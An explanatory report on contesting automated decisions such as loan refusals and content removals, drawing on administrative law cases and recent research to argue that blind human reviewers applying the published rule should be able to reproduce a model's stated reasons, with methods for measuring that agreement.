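# Contesting automated decisions: do human reviewers applying the published rule reach the model's reasons?

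## What it means to contest an automated decision

An automated decision is one that a model makes about a person, with no human deciding the individual case. Lenders use models to grant or refuse credit, and online platforms use them to remove posts and suspend accounts. People who lose out can often ask for a review, usually by a human, and EU data protection law gives them a right to contest some of these decisions. Would a reviewer who applied the same rule to the same case, without knowing the model's answer, reach the same decision, and for the same reasons?

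An invented lender makes the question concrete. It publishes the standard for its personal loans, and it refuses an application if:

- (a) the applicant's debt payments exceed 43% of income;
- (b) the applicant's credit history is under 24 months; or
- (c) the applicant defaulted on a debt in the last three years.

This is the lender's published rule, the written standard that its decisions are supposed to apply and that the person affected can read. The lettered parts are its clauses. Nobody at the lender applies them by hand. A model trained on past applications processes the bank statements and the credit file and produces a verdict, which is only the outcome (approve or refuse). The lender sends stated reasons with each refusal. These are the clauses, facts or factors that the model or the lender gives for the verdict.

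Say an applicant receives a refusal that cites clause (a). The lender then passes the file to a reviewer who sees the case and the rule but neither the verdict nor the reasons, an arrangement known as blind review. The reviewer might also refuse and also cite clause (a). But the reviewer might instead find debt payments of 38%, comfortably inside the limit, and refuse anyway because the credit history runs to only 19 months. The verdict survives and the reason does not, and the applicant has meanwhile spent a fortnight collecting payslips to argue about the wrong clause. (Whether clause (a) is what actually moved the model is a separate matter, which researchers call faithfulness.)

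### Contestability, recourse and justification

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give a deliberately narrow account of what it takes to contest an automated decision. They define contestability as providing the person affected with information they can use as "a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". "Revoked" here covers several remedies, including a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure. The definition applies to a single unfavourable decision that has already been made about one layperson. Huang and Grote also assume that the decision is fully automated. They leave aside the harder case in which an official takes the model's output only as advice, and the person must also work out what the official did with it.

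Huang and Grote distinguish information good enough to start a review (the triggering standard) from information good enough to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). They adopt the triggering standard, which requires the evidence to show a serious possibility of error. For the invented lender, a payslip that contradicts the income figure on file would meet this standard. Reversal requires more work, since someone has to recompute the ratio and check that neither of the other clauses applies. Full contestability covers both steps, because it is the ability of the person affected to challenge a past decision on stated grounds and have it reversed if the grounds hold. That requires a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision.

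Recourse is advice on what to change to get a different decision in the future, such as "Reduce your monthly payments by $100 and apply again." Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have secured an interview. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that someone seeking recourse assumes the decision is valid, while someone contesting it thinks it may be wrong. For example, advice to pay off debts doesn't help an applicant who is contesting a decision because the lender miscounted those debts.

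The parties to recourse also cooperate, whereas a lender facing a challenge may prefer that nobody find the error. Huang and Grote point out that recourse and contestation require different facts. Recourse needs features that a person can change, such as savings, while a complaint of discrimination depends on features like race or age that the person cannot easily change. One explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

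For Huang and Grote, justification concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, across the whole population it decides about. Experts produce the evidence, which is the model's track record and its fairness across groups. The developers and the institution bear the burden of proof, whereas the person affected bears it in a challenge to a single decision.

A model that is reliable in general can still be wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that flags a vegan, Yaojun, as at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. That reasoning is sensible in general, but Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with thalassemia tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to argue that he is in the other 5%, and the model's overall accuracy doesn't help him do that.

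*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) follows a different usage of "justification", in which an explanation describes how a single decision came about and a justification gives the reasons that make that decision acceptable. In that sense, a reviewer who writes "refused under clause (b), credit history 19 months" has given a justification. For simplicity, this report calls that a stated reason and keeps "justification" for the model as a whole. Brandes also points out that people cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded.

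### Three grounds of challenge

An applicant who says the lender got it wrong may mean that the facts are wrong, that the lender misapplied the rule, or that the rule itself is bad.

The applicant can first contest the facts. The file shows $1,800 in monthly debt payments, or 45% of the applicant's $4,000 monthly income, but $300 of those payments are for a car loan that the applicant finished repaying in the spring. The correct figure is $1,500, or 37.5%, so clause (a) does not apply. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage over a debt-to-income ratio that may rest on a clerical error or outdated data. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, would expose the error only if it happened to mention the ratio. Huang and Grote propose a simpler and better remedy, which is for the bank to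 show Aisha the record and ask her to confirm it.

Correcting the file does not always change the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues accept incorrect feature values (the facts fed to the model) as grounds for reversal when correcting them would change the decision. If the finished car loan had cost only $40 a month, the true ratio would be 44%, and the refusal would stand even though the file was wrong.

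A misapplied rule is a different kind of error, because the file is accurate. Suppose the applicant defaulted on a store card 40 months ago. Clause (c) covers only the last 36 months, so the default should not count, yet the refusal cites it. A trained model could easily make this mistake, because older defaults may well predict new ones and its training may not have taught it the 36-month limit.

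Some applicants object to the rule itself, without disputing the file or how the lender read the rule. An applicant whose payments are 45% of income may agree that the clause sets the limit at 43% but think that limit is arbitrary. A recent immigrant with 14 months of credit history and ten years of rent paid on time may think clause (b) is unfair to newcomers.

A reviewer bound by the published rule can decide whether the facts are wrong and whether the lender misapplied the clauses, but cannot decide that the rule is bad. A reviewer who works from the same uncorrected file will compute the same 45%, cite the same clause (a) and agree with the model. The review can catch the mistake in the file only if the applicant can raise the car loan with the reviewer.

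American welfare law drew much the same boundary long before anyone automated these decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (Brennan, 1970), the Supreme Court required New York to hold a hearing before it cut off a family's welfare payments. Brennan's opinion described two grounds on which recipients had challenged decisions: that the city had its facts wrong or had drawn a misleading picture from them, and that it had misapplied its rules to a particular case. The person deciding had to rely solely on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and should state the reasons and the evidence relied on. That person also could not have taken part in making the determination under review.

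Separating appeals about facts from appeals about policy is harder than it looks. After *Goldberg*, California kept paying benefits during an appeal only if an official, the Chief Referee, found that the appeal raised an issue of fact or judgment. If it raised only policy, the state could cut the payments before the hearing. Carter (1973), writing for a three-judge federal court in *Yee-Litt v. Richardson*, found that this sorting had denied prior hearings to people who had raised factual issues, even after the state rewrote its procedure to gather more information. Once, after a change in the law, the state reduced aid to thousands of recipients. It was sure that it had the facts right in each case, so it reasoned that anyone appealing could only be complaining about policy. This assumed that the state's facts were correct, which is what a factual appeal disputes. Carter called the distinction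 "unclear and unmanageable" and blamed the distinction, rather than the officials, for the errors.

One judge dissented in part. He noted that only five of the 49 wrongful denials the plaintiffs listed involved the distinction between fact and policy, and that the system had received 4,090 hearing requests in October 1972 alone. The five cases show that the categories can blur, but they give little indication of how often this happens.

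The lender would also have trouble telling these kinds of complaint apart. Suppose the $1,800 on file includes $500 of rent. The applicant might make the same complaint by saying that the debt figure is wrong, that rent is not a "debt payment" and the lender misread clause (a), or that the clause is a bad one because it is so unclear about rent. A lender that turned away every appeal labelled "disagrees with our policy" would turn away some that a reviewer could have decided.

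The distinction survives in current rules for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Under the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a state agency need not grant a hearing if the sole issue is a law that requires an automatic change for some or all beneficiaries. If people ask for a hearing before their services are due to end, a nearby provision requires the agency to maintain the services until the decision, unless the hearing establishes that the only issue is one of law or policy, whereas California had decided on paper, before the hearing, which kind of issue each case raised.

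*Goldberg*-style review has no place for a complaint about the rule itself. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes using appeals to inform rulemaking, through petitions for amendment, periodic reviews of recurring issues and a public register of appeals and the amendments that follow from them. Fifty newcomers with spotless rent records would each lose an appeal against clause (b), but together they would give the people who write the rule good reason to reconsider it.

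Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside challenges to the decision maker's own norms, but they judge a loan decision by whether the applicant would in fact repay, not by the published rule. By that test, rejecting an applicant at 45% who would have repaid in full is wrong, even though it is correct under clause (a). They would therefore admit evidence from outside the model's inputs. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and early drafts. Similarly, a signed contract for a better-paid job starting next month might show that a loan applicant will repay, but a reviewer bound by the rule has to ignore it because no clause mentions future income. This is a real drawback of holding reviewers to the rule. The advantage is that a reviewer can use the file to check today whether the rule was met, whereas nobody will know for years whether the applicant would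 repay.

### Broader views of contestability

Not everyone defines contestation this narrowly. In 2019 the Australian government consulted on ethical principles for AI, including contestability. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 published submissions that touched on it, from banks, technology companies, universities, community groups and individuals. Respondents disagreed about whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to accountability or fairness, but broadly agreed that it protects individuals against more powerful decision makers. Most pictured it as the existing process for challenging human decisions, with an internal review followed by an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Few asked whether procedures designed to catch human error would suit a model. Lyons and colleagues caution that the sample, which leans towards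 academia and business, leaves out many of the people automated decisions affect most.

Many submissions wanted wider grounds for challenging decisions, including a system's training data, its decision rules and its effects on whole groups. The process would then cover complaints about a bad rule and much of what Huang and Grote call justification. National Australia Bank warned that if a human remakes the decision, "there can be a lack of reproducibility". Lyons and colleagues raised a related practical question about whether the reviewer would check the input data, examine how the algorithm works or make a completely new decision, and what decision rules would apply to a new decision. One possible answer is to have a blind reviewer decide the case afresh under the published rule, so that a lender could measure how reproducible the decisions are.

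Lyons and colleagues also describe a case in which successful individual appeals did not stop the system from being used. Over four years, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed "robo-debt", to match welfare payments against tax returns and raise debts. The government sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing, although it legally had the burden of proof. A tribunal overturned some debts because of flaws in the system itself, but the government kept using the system until a class action led it to concede that the scheme was unlawful. Many recipients had never contested their notices.

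Experience like that helps explain the appeal of designing systems to be contestable. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) reviewed research published between 2016 and 2021 and concluded that a contestable system should be open to human intervention throughout its life, including during development. Their framework has five system features, such as explanations and tools for outside scrutiny, and six development practices, such as quality assurance and third-party oversight. The chance to request a human review is one of these eleven items. They present the framework as preliminary and intend it to be tested in particular settings.

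Huang and Grote object that this definition is too broad. They argue that much of what it covers is justification, and that the information that defends a model for a whole population can be quite different from what one applicant needs. The narrow definition is more useful for judging a reviewer's work because it gives the reviewer a single decision to get right. But Robo-debt is a strong argument that someone also has to do the rest of what the broad definition covers.

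### What affected people ask for

Most of this work is theoretical, but in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who might one day have to contest a decision. The 21 participants, interviewed in the summer of 2023, had all rented out their homes to short-term visitors. Each received a mock letter from their city warning that they had let their home illegally and could face a penalty of up to €21,750. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed. A model would have estimated the probability that a rental was illegal, and civil servants would have decided whether to investigate, so the model would have informed decisions rather than made them.

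Every participant first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers had given them a list of factors and how much each added to the risk, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for an anonymous report, but this did not satisfy them. One participant wanted to be told what he or she had done wrong, and said, "Don't give me these numbers." Many also asked for the policy behind the decision so that they could check their own conduct against it. In terms of the lender's case, they wanted to know which clause applied and which fact triggered it.

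What participants would contest depended on whether they imagined that they had broken the rules, rented the home out with a valid licence, or never rented it out. Some began to question the algorithm itself, but only in the last case, because it is hard to prove that something never happened. Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they could not see how they would use the information. Those with experience in AI fairness were willing to question the model and its development.

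Participants generally preferred a human reviewer and wanted one who would listen. Many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to make the contest more equal. They thought challenging the system as a whole would be more feasible if people did it together. They resented the work involved because they felt that correcting the machine's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for their time.

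The participants were reacting to an imagined letter. All of them held at least a bachelor's degree, and a few admitted they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. Poorer or less educated people facing a real penalty might well want different help, but they seem unlikely to have more use for a street code score of +3.87.

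## Why an appeal needs reasons that a second person can check

Someone who appeals a refusal can ask the reviewer either to decide the case again or to check the reasons already given. In a fresh decision, the reviewer applies the rule to the file from the start, regardless of any earlier reasons. In a review of reasons, the reviewer checks whether the file and the rule support the stated ground. Suppose the invented lender refuses an applicant under clause (a), but the applicant's debts turn out to be within the limit. In a review of reasons, the reviewer would overturn the refusal. In a fresh decision, the reviewer could refuse the applicant again under clause (b) because their credit history is too short.

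### The Chenery doctrine

American courts have worked out in detail what it means to review an official body's reasons. The leading case concerned Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company reorganising under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC was considering the plans, the company's officers, directors and controlling stockholders bought preferred stock that was due to become common stock in the new company. Although nobody alleged fraud, the SEC made them surrender the stock at cost plus dividends because it believed courts forbade managers to trade in their company's stock during a reorganisation.

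Courts had laid down no such ban, so the order could not stand. The Supreme Court's first decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) required an agency's grounds to be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained". The SEC then reconsidered the case and reached the same result on different grounds, relying on the standards in the Holding Company Act and its own experience of utility reorganisations. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947.

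The 1947 opinion restated the rule that lawyers now call the Chenery doctrine. When Congress has left a judgment to an agency, a court must assess it "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency". If those grounds are inadequate, the court cannot uphold the decision on better ones, because it would then be making a choice that Congress gave to the agency. The agency must also state its grounds clearly enough that the court doesn't have to guess at them. An appeal court may, however, affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reasons, as Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*.

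The Supreme Court's DACA decision (2020) set out two options for an agency whose grounds fail. The agency can explain its original reasoning more fully, or it can make a new decision on any grounds it likes and follow the procedure for a new decision. DACA protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended the programme on the sole ground that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, her successor defended the same decision with further reasons, including doubts about the programme's legality and a preference for legislation. The Court refused to consider the further reasons because the department had attached them to the old decision instead of making a new one.

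Chenery binds federal agencies, not private lenders or platforms. According to Cobbe, Lee and Singh's *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), British administrative law gives officials no general duty to give reasons, and courts mostly examine the process rather than the merits of a decision. EU institutions do have such a duty. Brandes notes that the EU's Court of Justice treats inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

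### Comparing the reviewer's answer with the model's

Suppose the lender refuses an application under clause (a), sends the file to a blind reviewer, and then compares the two answers. The reviewer may agree or disagree with the lender on the verdict, and also on the main clause.

| Blind reviewer's answer | What the applicant learns | What the reviewer learns | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
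| Same verdict, same reason: refuses under (a) | The debt figure is the thing to dispute | The rule, read independently, supports the refusal | The model and the rule agree on this file, though the file may be wrong |
| Same verdict, different reason: refuses under (b), with 19 months of history | The letter named the wrong issue, or only one of two | Evidence about debt does not answer the ground for refusal | The refusal may be right, but the letter needs correcting |
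| Different verdict, same clause in dispute: approves, because debts are 38% | The challenge succeeds on the issue in the letter | The disagreement is about one figure | Someone can look for a specific fault, such as counting rent as debt |
| Different verdict, different reason: approves, and thinks the only close question was 25 months of history | The challenge succeeds, but the letter was no guide to it | The model may be relying on something outside the rule | One case cannot locate the fault, so the lender has to examine more |

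The second row matters most, but a lender that records only verdicts will miss it because it will count the case as a refusal upheld. Suppose the applicant uses payslips to prove that the debt figure was wrong. The applicant also has an old credit card account, opened under a previous surname, that would bring the credit history to 26 months, but doesn't mention it because the letter didn't mention credit history. The reviewer doesn't rely on the debt figure and refuses under clause (b) because the credit history is too short, so the applicant loses despite having evidence that would have won the appeal.

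The model's reason and the reviewer's reason can differ and both be true. If the debts are 45% of income and the history is 19 months, the applicant fails both clauses, and each reason refers to one of them. The lender can tell this case from one in which the model's reason was false if it asks reviewers to record every clause that applies, with the figure behind it.

A lender might answer that the applicant would have lost anyway. American judges face much the same argument, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to consider whether an agency's error did any harm. That requirement is in tension with Chenery. Bagley's *A Small Step to a Better APA* (2025) reports that appeal courts commonly excuse a factual mistake on a peripheral point. More controversially, they excuse serious errors if the evidence is so strong that the agency would surely decide the same way again.

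The Supreme Court took up the conflict in a 2025 case about e-cigarettes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had promised to consider manufacturers' plans for keeping their products away from minors, but failed to review them individually. It argued that this made no difference because it had read some of the plans and found all of those inadequate. The Court accepted that a case may not need to be sent back when only one of many findings is unsound, but it left the full answer for later. *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) explains that proof that the agency would have reached the same result does not necessarily settle the matter. Bagley would like courts to be fairly forgiving because he doubts that excusing more errors would make agencies much more careless.

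If the applicant has seen the 19-month figure and has no answer to it, the lender can reasonably argue that the applicant would have lost anyway. But if nobody has asked the applicant about the figure, the reviewer cannot know whether the applicant has an answer.

### The argument for reproducible reasons

Stated reasons are reproducible if a second person, applying the published rule to the same file without seeing those reasons, reaches the same ones. The argument that appeals need reproducible reasons begins with notice. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to the system-wide regulation that recent American proposals focus on. Notice is a basic part of due process because a hearing is of little use to someone who has prepared to answer the wrong case. If the decision letter cites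 clause (a) but any human reading the file would apply clause (b), the applicant has not had notice of the case they must answer.

Clear reasons may also make people more willing to accept a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites procedural justice research that finds this effect even when the decision is unfavourable. This makes their accuracy more important, because a clear letter citing the wrong clause could lead people to accept refusals they could have overturned.

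Reasons also help people find errors. A person can check "debt payments of $1,800 on an income of $4,000" against a bank statement, but not "overall risk profile". Brandes cites an Australian statute that requires this kind of detail. Where the law requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on material facts and refer to the evidence. When a blind reviewer with the same papers arrives at a different clause, someone may have made a mistake, both clauses may apply, or the rule may be unclear. In each case, the lender knows which figures to look at.

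Equal treatment also depends on reasons that a second person can check. Suppose two applicants have identical files, but one letter cites clause (a) and the other cites clause (b). One applicant collects payslips and the other looks for old account statements, so their chances on appeal differ even though nothing in the rule justifies the difference. A model that always gives the same output for the same input would avoid this problem, but it might ignore the 36-month limit in clause (c) for every applicant. The model's reasons need to be consistent with the rule, and checking that requires someone other than the model to apply the rule.

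Some unequal treatment shows up only across many cases. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a $365,000 settlement that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won from iTutorGroup in 2023. The commission used pooled results to show that the company's hiring algorithm filtered out applicants over 55, which a rejected applicant could hardly have discovered from one letter.

Finally, an appeal needs protection against reasons that the decision maker invents afterwards. In the DACA case, the Supreme Court said that an agency that wants to rely on new reasons should make a new decision. The Court explained that this gives the people affected a full and timely chance to respond, makes everyone more confident that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and keeps the reasons from changing while opponents contest them. Brandes adds that a record written later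 may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

Prompt reasons give less protection when a computer writes them, since software can produce a plausible one within a second of the refusal. If a blind reviewer, who hasn't seen the letter, also finds that clause (a) decides the case, the file and the rule support that reason, whenever the lender wrote it. But blind review doesn't test faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually refused the application for that reason.

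*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that courts rely less on reviewing each decision and defer to an agency that has audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency could often reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so oversight would cost less. An individual applicant cannot learn from an audit what to dispute, but audits can be combined with checks on the reasons for individual decisions. A lender could have blind reviewers decide a sample of refusals again and include in its audit how often they agreed on the reasons.

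### When a person decides afresh

One objection is that none of this matters if a person decides the appeal from scratch. Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes four forms that a contest might take. A person might make a new decision without using the model, or might decide while taking the model's assessment or the applicant's objections into account. Alternatively, a person might check the inputs and the processing and then have the model decide again, or the model might issue a new decision with no human involved.

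Wachter and colleagues conclude that if a person disregards the model entirely, an explanation of the original decision may be informative but will have no practical effect on the new one. In the other three forms, an explanation can help the applicant find grounds for a challenge, such as inaccurate data or a doubtful inference. They also argue that the GDPR doesn't make an explanation a precondition for contesting a decision. They wrote before the regulation took effect and thought it was unclear which form would prevail.

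The model's reasons do not bind a reviewer who starts again, but the applicant has to decide whether to appeal, and what evidence to send, before that reviewer opens the file. The original letter is often the applicant's only guide. If it leads the applicant to send payslips when the credit history is incomplete, the reviewer will make the fresh decision without the missing credit records. Many people never appeal, so the model's reason is the only one they will get.

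Under the DACA decision, an agency that decides afresh may use new grounds, but it has to follow the procedure for a new decision. By the same logic, a reviewer who finds that clause (a) fails and clause (b) applies should tell the applicant so and allow a reply before refusing. A lender that did this every time would remove much of the unfairness of citing the wrong clause, but appeals would take longer. The lender would still have to compare the reviewer's reasons with the model's to learn how often its letters mislead people.

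An applicant may also have less protection once a person makes a new decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that the Article 22(3) safeguards apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a human makes the second decision, with or without the model's help, the applicant can no longer use those safeguards to challenge the result. This is another reason to make sure that the case the applicant has to answer is correct before the reviewer decides.

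### Human officials also give reasons afterwards

One objection to holding a model to this standard is that people fail it too. In an experiment, Spamann and Klöhn had judges decide a criminal appeal and explain their reasoning in a short paragraph. *Judge AI* (2026), which compares those judges with a GPT model, reports that sympathy seems to have influenced the judges' decisions, yet none of them mentioned it. Three judges reversed the conviction even though their own reasoning suggested that they meant to affirm it. The judges had at most an hour, unlike in real life, which may explain some of the errors but seems less likely to explain why nobody mentioned sympathy.

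The legal rule against late reasons also applies to human officials. In the DACA case, the responsible Secretary herself gave the government's new reasons, and a dissenting justice argued that the rule should apply only to lawyers. The Supreme Court disagreed, because "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

A better reply is that a blind reviewer can test a human official's stated reasons, sincere or not, in the same way as a model's, by applying the rule to the file and checking whether it leads to the same clause. Testing officials this way also sets a fair standard for the model. If two experienced loan officers working separately often name different clauses, it would be unreasonable to demand near-perfect agreement from software. How often human reviewers agree is an empirical question.

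The test can miss the real motive for a decision. A judge might decide a case out of sympathy but cite a precedent that any colleague would also have cited, so the reason would be reproducible while the sympathy stayed hidden. Stewart notes that lawyers can cross-examine a human decision maker but cannot get testimony from an algorithm, and argues that affected people should therefore be able to test the system with altered inputs.

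### How strong are explanations as grounds for reversal?

The most technical objection comes from Freiesleben and colleagues, who argue that the usual explanations of models give people little reason to expect a reversal. In a loan case, let *p(x)* be the true probability that someone with features *x* will repay, and let *τ* be the lowest probability that the lender will risk. The features warrant approval if *p(x)* is above *τ*, and refusal otherwise. The lender never sees *p(x)*. It has a model's estimate, based on whatever features are in the file. Errors can therefore arise at four levels, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

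- Normative contestability: the lender refused someone who would in fact have repaid.
- Epistemic contestability: the lender refused someone whose true features warrant approval, whether or not that person would have repaid.
- Somewhere contestability: the model makes a wrong decision for some combination of features close to the applicant's.
- Somewhere inaccuracy: the model's probability is wrong for some combination of features close to the applicant's, even if no decision changes.

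Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three popular kinds of explanation reach only the bottom two levels, even when people combine them with correct intuitions about lending. A counterfactual explanation might show that the model would have approved an applicant if their monthly debt had been $5 lower. If two applicants that similar deserve the same decision, the model has misjudged one of them, but the mistake could be the hypothetical approval rather than the actual refusal. The intuition can also be wrong, because some rules have sharp limits. A lender may properly approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old.

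Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs around one case. Suppose that in this formula, asking for a bigger loan improves the chance of approval. If the formula fits well enough, and common sense is right that a bigger request shouldn't help, then the model's probability is wrong for some similar case, though perhaps by too little to change any decision. A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model almost always gives similar applicants the same decision. Suppose the model refuses nearly all similar applicants with a short credit history, but by a sound rule of thumb, a high income and low debts are enough for approval. If enough similar applicants fit both descriptions, the model must have decided wrongly for at least one of them, but it may not be this applicant.

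Three other kinds of evidence can support a reversal, according to Freiesleben and colleagues. The first is predictive multiplicity, where models that perform about equally well overall disagree about individuals. For example, a lender could train 100 such models on the same data, varying choices as arbitrary as a random seed, and find that 30 would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse. If the applicant's features warrant approval, 70 models are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of misjudging this applicant. In general, if a share *q* of the models would approve, the chance of error is at least the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*.

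This assumes that the file is accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it picked. The 30% also describes the lender's way of producing models, and does not show that this refusal is one of the mistakes. The figure seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it.

The second kind of evidence is incorrect feature values. Applicants would get "what-if" access, which would let them run the model on a limited set of alternative inputs to see whether a correction would change the outcome. The proof that a changed outcome justifies reversal assumes that the model is right about the corrected features. The lender can hardly dispute that without doubting its own model.

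Finally, applicants could bring overruling evidence from outside the model's inputs, like the notes and drafts of the student accused of cheating. Such evidence is usually the closest anyone can get to normative contestability at the time of the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible models, adding evidence never increases the expected number of people misjudged. But in practice, the lender has no model for whatever document an applicant brings, so the two sides have to negotiate. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that all three kinds of evidence could cost lenders money, and that what-if access might expose trade secrets.

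These results are convincing about explanations of how a model behaves on cases similar to the applicant's. A reason under a published rule is instead a claim about the applicant's own case, here that debt payments are 45% of income, above the limit of 43%. If the true figure is 37.5%, the reason is wrong, and the reviewer can establish this with a calculator, without assuming that the model handles the corrected figure properly. The applicant can also tell from the stated clause which entry in the file to check. Reversal still depends on the other two clauses.

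None of this helps an applicant who cannot see the figures. Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail: the person gets no reason, gets a reason without the evidence behind it, has evidence but nowhere to take it, finds a forum with no clear standards, or wins but nothing is corrected. He collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, 120 of them resolved. Among the resolved cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11.

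Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and he coded them all himself. In borderline cases, he counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so some strong cases may have ended up in the access group because they were strong. All six challenges to online platforms failed despite full scrutiny of the system, because a US law known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability. The numbers therefore don't measure how much difference evidence makes. But an applicant to the invented lender who receives "clause (a), 45%" still can't find the finished car loan without the list of debts that produced the figure.

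## How agreement on reasons is measured

A lender or platform can measure how often human reviewers reach the same reasons as its model by having them decide some of the model's cases again. The result depends heavily on the choice of cases, what the reviewers see and what counts as the same reason.

### Running a blind test

Imagine a platform that removes posts under a published rule with ten numbered clauses. Clause 1 bans threats, clause 3 bans slurs, clause 4 bans harassment and clause 9 bans posting someone's private information. A sound test of its model would go like this:

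1. Draw cases at random from all the decisions the model made in a given period, including posts it kept.
2. Fix the version of the rule, so that the reviewer applies the text in force on the day of each decision.
3. Give the reviewer the same evidence the model had.
4. Hide the model's verdict and reasons.
5. Have the reviewer record a verdict, the main clause, any other clause that applies, and the facts or words that support each one.
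6. Compare the two answers, using a definition of a match that the platform wrote down beforehand.

The version of the rule matters because rules change. If the lender from the earlier sections raised its debt limit from 43% to 45% last month, a reviewer using the new limit would approve an applicant at 44% whom the model had correctly refused under the old one. Differences in evidence can also cause disagreement. A reviewer who can open the whole thread may see that an apparent threat is a song lyric. That is useful to know, but if the model had only the post, the disagreement comes from the missing context rather than the reading of clause 1. Matching the evidence is hard when a model uses hundreds of variables, because someone has to turn them into a file that a person can read.

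Blind review matters even more for reasons than for verdicts. Suppose a loan applicant fails both clause (a), on debt, and clause (b), on credit history. A reviewer who has read "refused under clause (a)" will probably check the debt figure first, confirm it, and stop. The lender would record agreement on the reason, although the same reviewer might have cited clause (b) if they had not seen the model's reason. Reviewers may also be reluctant to contradict a system their employer chose.

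The choice of cases can also reveal the model's verdicts. A reviewer who receives only removed posts knows the verdict on every one, which is one reason to include posts that the model kept.

A blind test differs from an ordinary appeal, where the reviewer often sees the original decision and any new evidence. A platform could measure how much the original decision sways reviewers by showing it to a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the two groups.

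### What counts as the same reason

The simplest way to compare the model's reasons with the reviewer's is to check whether they cite the same clause. Comparing the facts behind them shows finer differences. For example, both may cite clause (a) but be based on different totals for debt payments, $1,800 in one and $2,100 in the other.

In moderation, the unit of comparison can also be a passage of text. If the model marks six words as the violation and the reviewer marks the same six plus four more, a test that requires identical passages gives a score of zero. A common overlap measure, which divides twice the number of shared words by the sum of the two word counts, gives 12/16, or 75%.

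The last common unit is the scored factor, like the +3.87 for a street code in the mock letter about holiday rentals. People don't score factors when they read a file, so a tester would have to compare the model's top few factors with the reasons the reviewer named. If the reviewer also gives scores, correlation is a poor measure of agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out that two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if one is always higher than the other.

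Using coarser categories raises raw agreement, because merging two categories can turn a mismatch into a match but never the reverse. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared, at several levels of detail, the free-text predictions two language models made after reading step-by-step explanations. The predictions were identical in 53% of cases and overlapped by 63% word by word, and the models agreed on whether the question was answerable in 77% of cases.

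People also divide up reasons differently. In *Automatic Detection of Causality in Requirement Artifacts* (2021), annotators who labelled causes and effects in software requirements agreed at least 84% of the time in most categories, but only 76% of the time on whether a sentence had a single cause or a single effect. Some annotators probably split one cause into several. Loan officers might similarly differ on whether "high debts and low income" is one reason or two.

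Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had language models judge whether a person or an AI had written a text and explain their answers. Pairs of models largely cited the same evidence but agreed less on which piece of it had decided the verdict.

The best unit for measuring agreement is probably the coarsest one that still tells the affected person what to dispute. For the loan applicant, that is the clause together with the figure behind it. A category as broad as "financial reasons" would produce high agreement but wouldn't tell the applicant what to dispute.

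### A worked example with 200 posts

The platform draws 200 posts at random and has one blind reviewer decide them again.

| | Reviewer removes | Reviewer keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model removes | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Model keeps | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of cases. Here it is 170/200, or 85%.

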